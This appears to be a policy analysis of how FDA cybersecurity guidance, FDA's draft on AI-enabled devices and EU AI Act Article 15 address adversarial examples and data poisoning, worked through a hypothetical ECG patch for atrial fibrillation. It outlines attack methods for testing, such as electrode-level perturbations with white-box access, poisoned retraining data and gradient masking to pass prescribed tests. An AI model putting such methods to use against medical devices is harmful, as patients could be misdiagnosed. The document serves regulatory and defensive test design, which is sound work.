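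FDA considers harm to patients, not business risks, when it assesses safety and effectiveness. Getting insurance claims paid is perhaps the most plausible motive for an attack, but a clinic that perturbs images only for that reason may therefore fall outside FDA's review unless patients receive treatment they don't need.

The recommended tests come from conventional software security. They include penetration testing, in which people try to break into the device, and fuzz testing, in which software sends it malformed or unexpected data. Neither is likely to reveal an adversarial example unless the testers set out to find one. A perturbed heart trace has the right format, length and voltage range, so checks on those properties will not reject it. Random changes to a trace seldom come close to the change that would most increase the model's error.

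FDA warns that cryptographic authentication verifies the integrity of data but not its validity, and recommends also checking that values fall within safe limits. A range check would still miss a steady bias in a glucose sensor if the readings stayed within those limits.

One part of the guidance fits machine learning badly. FDA considers a change to an algorithm unlikely to affect cybersecurity if the device's architecture, software structure and connectivity stay the same, and it accepts much shorter documentation for such changes. Retraining a neural network on new recordings could fit that description, but it can change which perturbations fool the model, and it is also when poisoned recordings would take effect.

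### The draft guidance on AI-enabled devices

FDA addresses attacks on models directly in a draft from January 2025, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* lists the AI-specific risks that the agency links to cybersecurity:

- data poisoning;
- model inversion or stealing, in which someone extracts training data or copies the model;
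- model evasion, the category that includes adversarial examples;
- data leakage;
- exploitation of overfitting, where a model has learned its training data too closely;
- manipulation of the model's biases;
- performance drift.

According to Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*, the draft supplements the general cybersecurity guidance. A maker would therefore add these threats to the threat model it already has to prepare.

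In the draft's advice on validation, FDA also asks makers to assess robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data", as far as the risk justifies it. Makers should set success criteria before the study and give clinical reasons for them. The test recordings should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. If clinicians provided the correct labels, makers should report how much the clinicians disagreed. For short single-lead ECGs, that figure would show how many apparent failures under attack might reflect disagreement about the original diagnosis.

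FDA has not yet finalized the draft. For fiscal 2026, the agency put it on its B-list, which MedTech Dive describes as work that depends on resources. On 1 October 2026, FDA moved it to the top-priority list for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The agency took comments on its priorities until 30 November. A place on the top list doesn't guarantee publication, since FDA dropped four documents from a previous year's list.

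### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, addresses adversarial examples in binding law. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under Article 15(5), they must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit their vulnerabilities. Makers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, poisoning of pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

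The reference to pre-trained components is useful for medicine because many companies may build on the same public encoder. The reference to third parties fits less well, because a patient who puts an ECG patch on a healthy friend is an authorised user and exploits no flaw in the software.

A medical device that uses AI as a safety component, or is itself an AI system, counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act if the EU's device rules require an outside body to assess it. Those rules place most diagnostic software in class IIa or above, which generally must be assessed by a notified body, an organisation that national authorities appoint to check products. The device rules already require software makers to manage information-security risks and to specify protection against unauthorised access. The AI Act adds its own requirements, but the maker can cover both sets in one technical file,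 and the notified body checks them together.

The Act originally applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but changes made in 2026 moved the date to 2 August 2028. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, including software for triaging emergency patients, the duties apply from 2 December 2027. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a revision of the device rules under which Article 15 would no longer apply directly to medical devices, and the Commission could add equivalent requirements through the device rules instead. A company planning a product for 2028 therefore has to keep track of both the Act and the proposed revision.

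### What the texts leave open

The table compares the four texts on the details that a researcher would need in order to repeat a robustness test.

| Text | Force in December 2026 | Size of perturbation | Attack to run on the model | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | Binding | None | None | "Reasonable assurance" |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Recommendation | None | None, though it lists general security tests | Maker sets and justifies it |
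| FDA draft on AI | Draft recommendation | None | None, though it names evasion and poisoning | Maker sets it in advance |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding on devices from August 2028 | None | None, though it names adversarial examples and poisoning | "Appropriate" level |

More specific documents may fill some of the gaps. Hogan Lovells points to AAMI CR515:2025, in which a US standards body gives detailed advice on threat modelling for machine-learning devices. Under the AI Act, a maker that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. A future standard could therefore specify an attack or a bound without a change to the law.

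### The file for an ECG patch

Suppose a company makes a single-lead patch that a patient wears on the chest for two weeks. The patch sends its recording by Bluetooth to a phone, which forwards it to a server where a neural network looks for atrial fibrillation. A cardiologist then reads the report. In FDA's view, Bluetooth alone makes the patch a cyber device. In Europe, a notified body would assess it, so the AI Act would treat it as high-risk.

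The main documents would be these:

| Subject | United States | European Union, from August 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Threat model of patch, phone, server and update system, with stated assumptions | Risk management that covers foreseeable misuse, and measures against the attacks in Article 15 |
| Design | Diagrams of all connections, of how updates arrive and of how one attack could harm many patients | Description of the system and its security measures in the technical file |
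| Components | Software bill of materials, with known vulnerabilities and support dates | Description of any pre-trained components and how the maker used them |
| Data | Origin, labelling, storage and independence of test data (draft) | Data governance, including checks for errors and bias |
| Tests | Security test reports, with the testers' independence; validation against criteria set in advance (draft) | Test reports against metrics and thresholds set in advance |
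| Users | Security instructions and the software bill of materials | Instructions that state the tested level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| After sale | Plan for monitoring, disclosure and patches | Monitoring plan and reports of serious incidents |

The diagram of harm to many patients matters for this patch because every wearer depends on the same network. Replacing one file on the server could make the network miss atrial fibrillation in all of them.

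The company needs no perturbation bound for the Bluetooth and internet links. If the patch authenticates each block of samples, the company can test whether the server rejects altered and replayed blocks, whatever the size of the change.

Authentication does not protect the electrodes, so the company has to decide how large a false voltage an attacker could introduce there. Suppose it aims a transmitter at the patch from a metre away and finds that the interference adds at most 40 microvolts to the recording after filtering. It could then use full knowledge of the network to compute perturbations of up to 40 microvolts, restrict them to frequencies that pass the filter, and apply them at random times. This bound has a physical basis, although a stronger transmitter or a shorter distance would raise it.

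The company also needs a pass mark. Say it wants to show with 95% confidence that the attack hides no more than 2% of the episodes of atrial fibrillation that the network normally detects. If the attack hides none of n episodes from different patients, the company needs

0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives n = 149. If it hides one, the company needs 236. Even then, the result applies only to the attack that the company ran. It would also have to count false alarms.

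A competitor could instead take the 10-microvolt bound that Han and colleagues appear to have used on stored files, run one step of FGSM, and report that its patch is robust to adversarial examples. None of the four texts rules this out in advance. A reviewer would have to notice that the bound is unrelated to the patch and that the attack was weak.

### Fixed tests or a threat model from the maker

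The competitor's file is a good argument for fixed tests. A company that chooses its own attacker has a reason to choose a weak one. Hospitals can't compare two patches tested against different attacks, and a small company may not know how to design a strong attack. FDA has already considered common tests for another technology, generative AI in medical devices, in a discussion paper released for public comment in August 2026 (FDA, 2026). According to Katten, the paper proposes a "competency assessment" that borrows from the training of doctors and combines benchmark tests with confirmation in clinical use. The paper also proposes adjusting regulation to a device's autonomy and the clinical importance of its output.

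Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance. It asks 26 questions and would not cover the patch, whose network only assigns labels. In September, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the two-part view of risk but asked FDA to refine it.

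Device makers have resisted uniform rules for AI more generally. RAPS reports that two industry associations objected to a one-size-fits-all approach in the January 2025 draft, which they said focused on complex devices and neglected simpler ones. They have a commercial interest in flexible rules, but the medical evidence supports part of their case. No single perturbation bound suits both an atrial fibrillation detector and a heart attack detector. A fixed bound would also reward companies for training against it, even when this makes the model less accurate on unaltered recordings. Companies might also pass the test by hiding the model's gradient from the prescribed attack.

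These objections apply mainly to a fixed bound and a fixed attack. Regulators could standardise the attacker's access and effort and let the maker set the size of the perturbation. FDA already takes this approach when it has every maker assume a hostile network and explain what an adversary there could do to the maker's own device. For the patch, a common rule could require testers to know the model and any defence, adapt their attack to both, and report accuracy on unaltered recordings beside every result, while the company would still have to justify its 40-microvolt limit on the perturbation.

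Such a rule would depend on who runs the test. FDA already asks makers to state how independent their security testers are from the developers, and to submit the original report when an outside firm did the testing. If FDA asked the same for attacks on the model, a reviewer could see the attacks that succeeded as well as the one the company chose to present.
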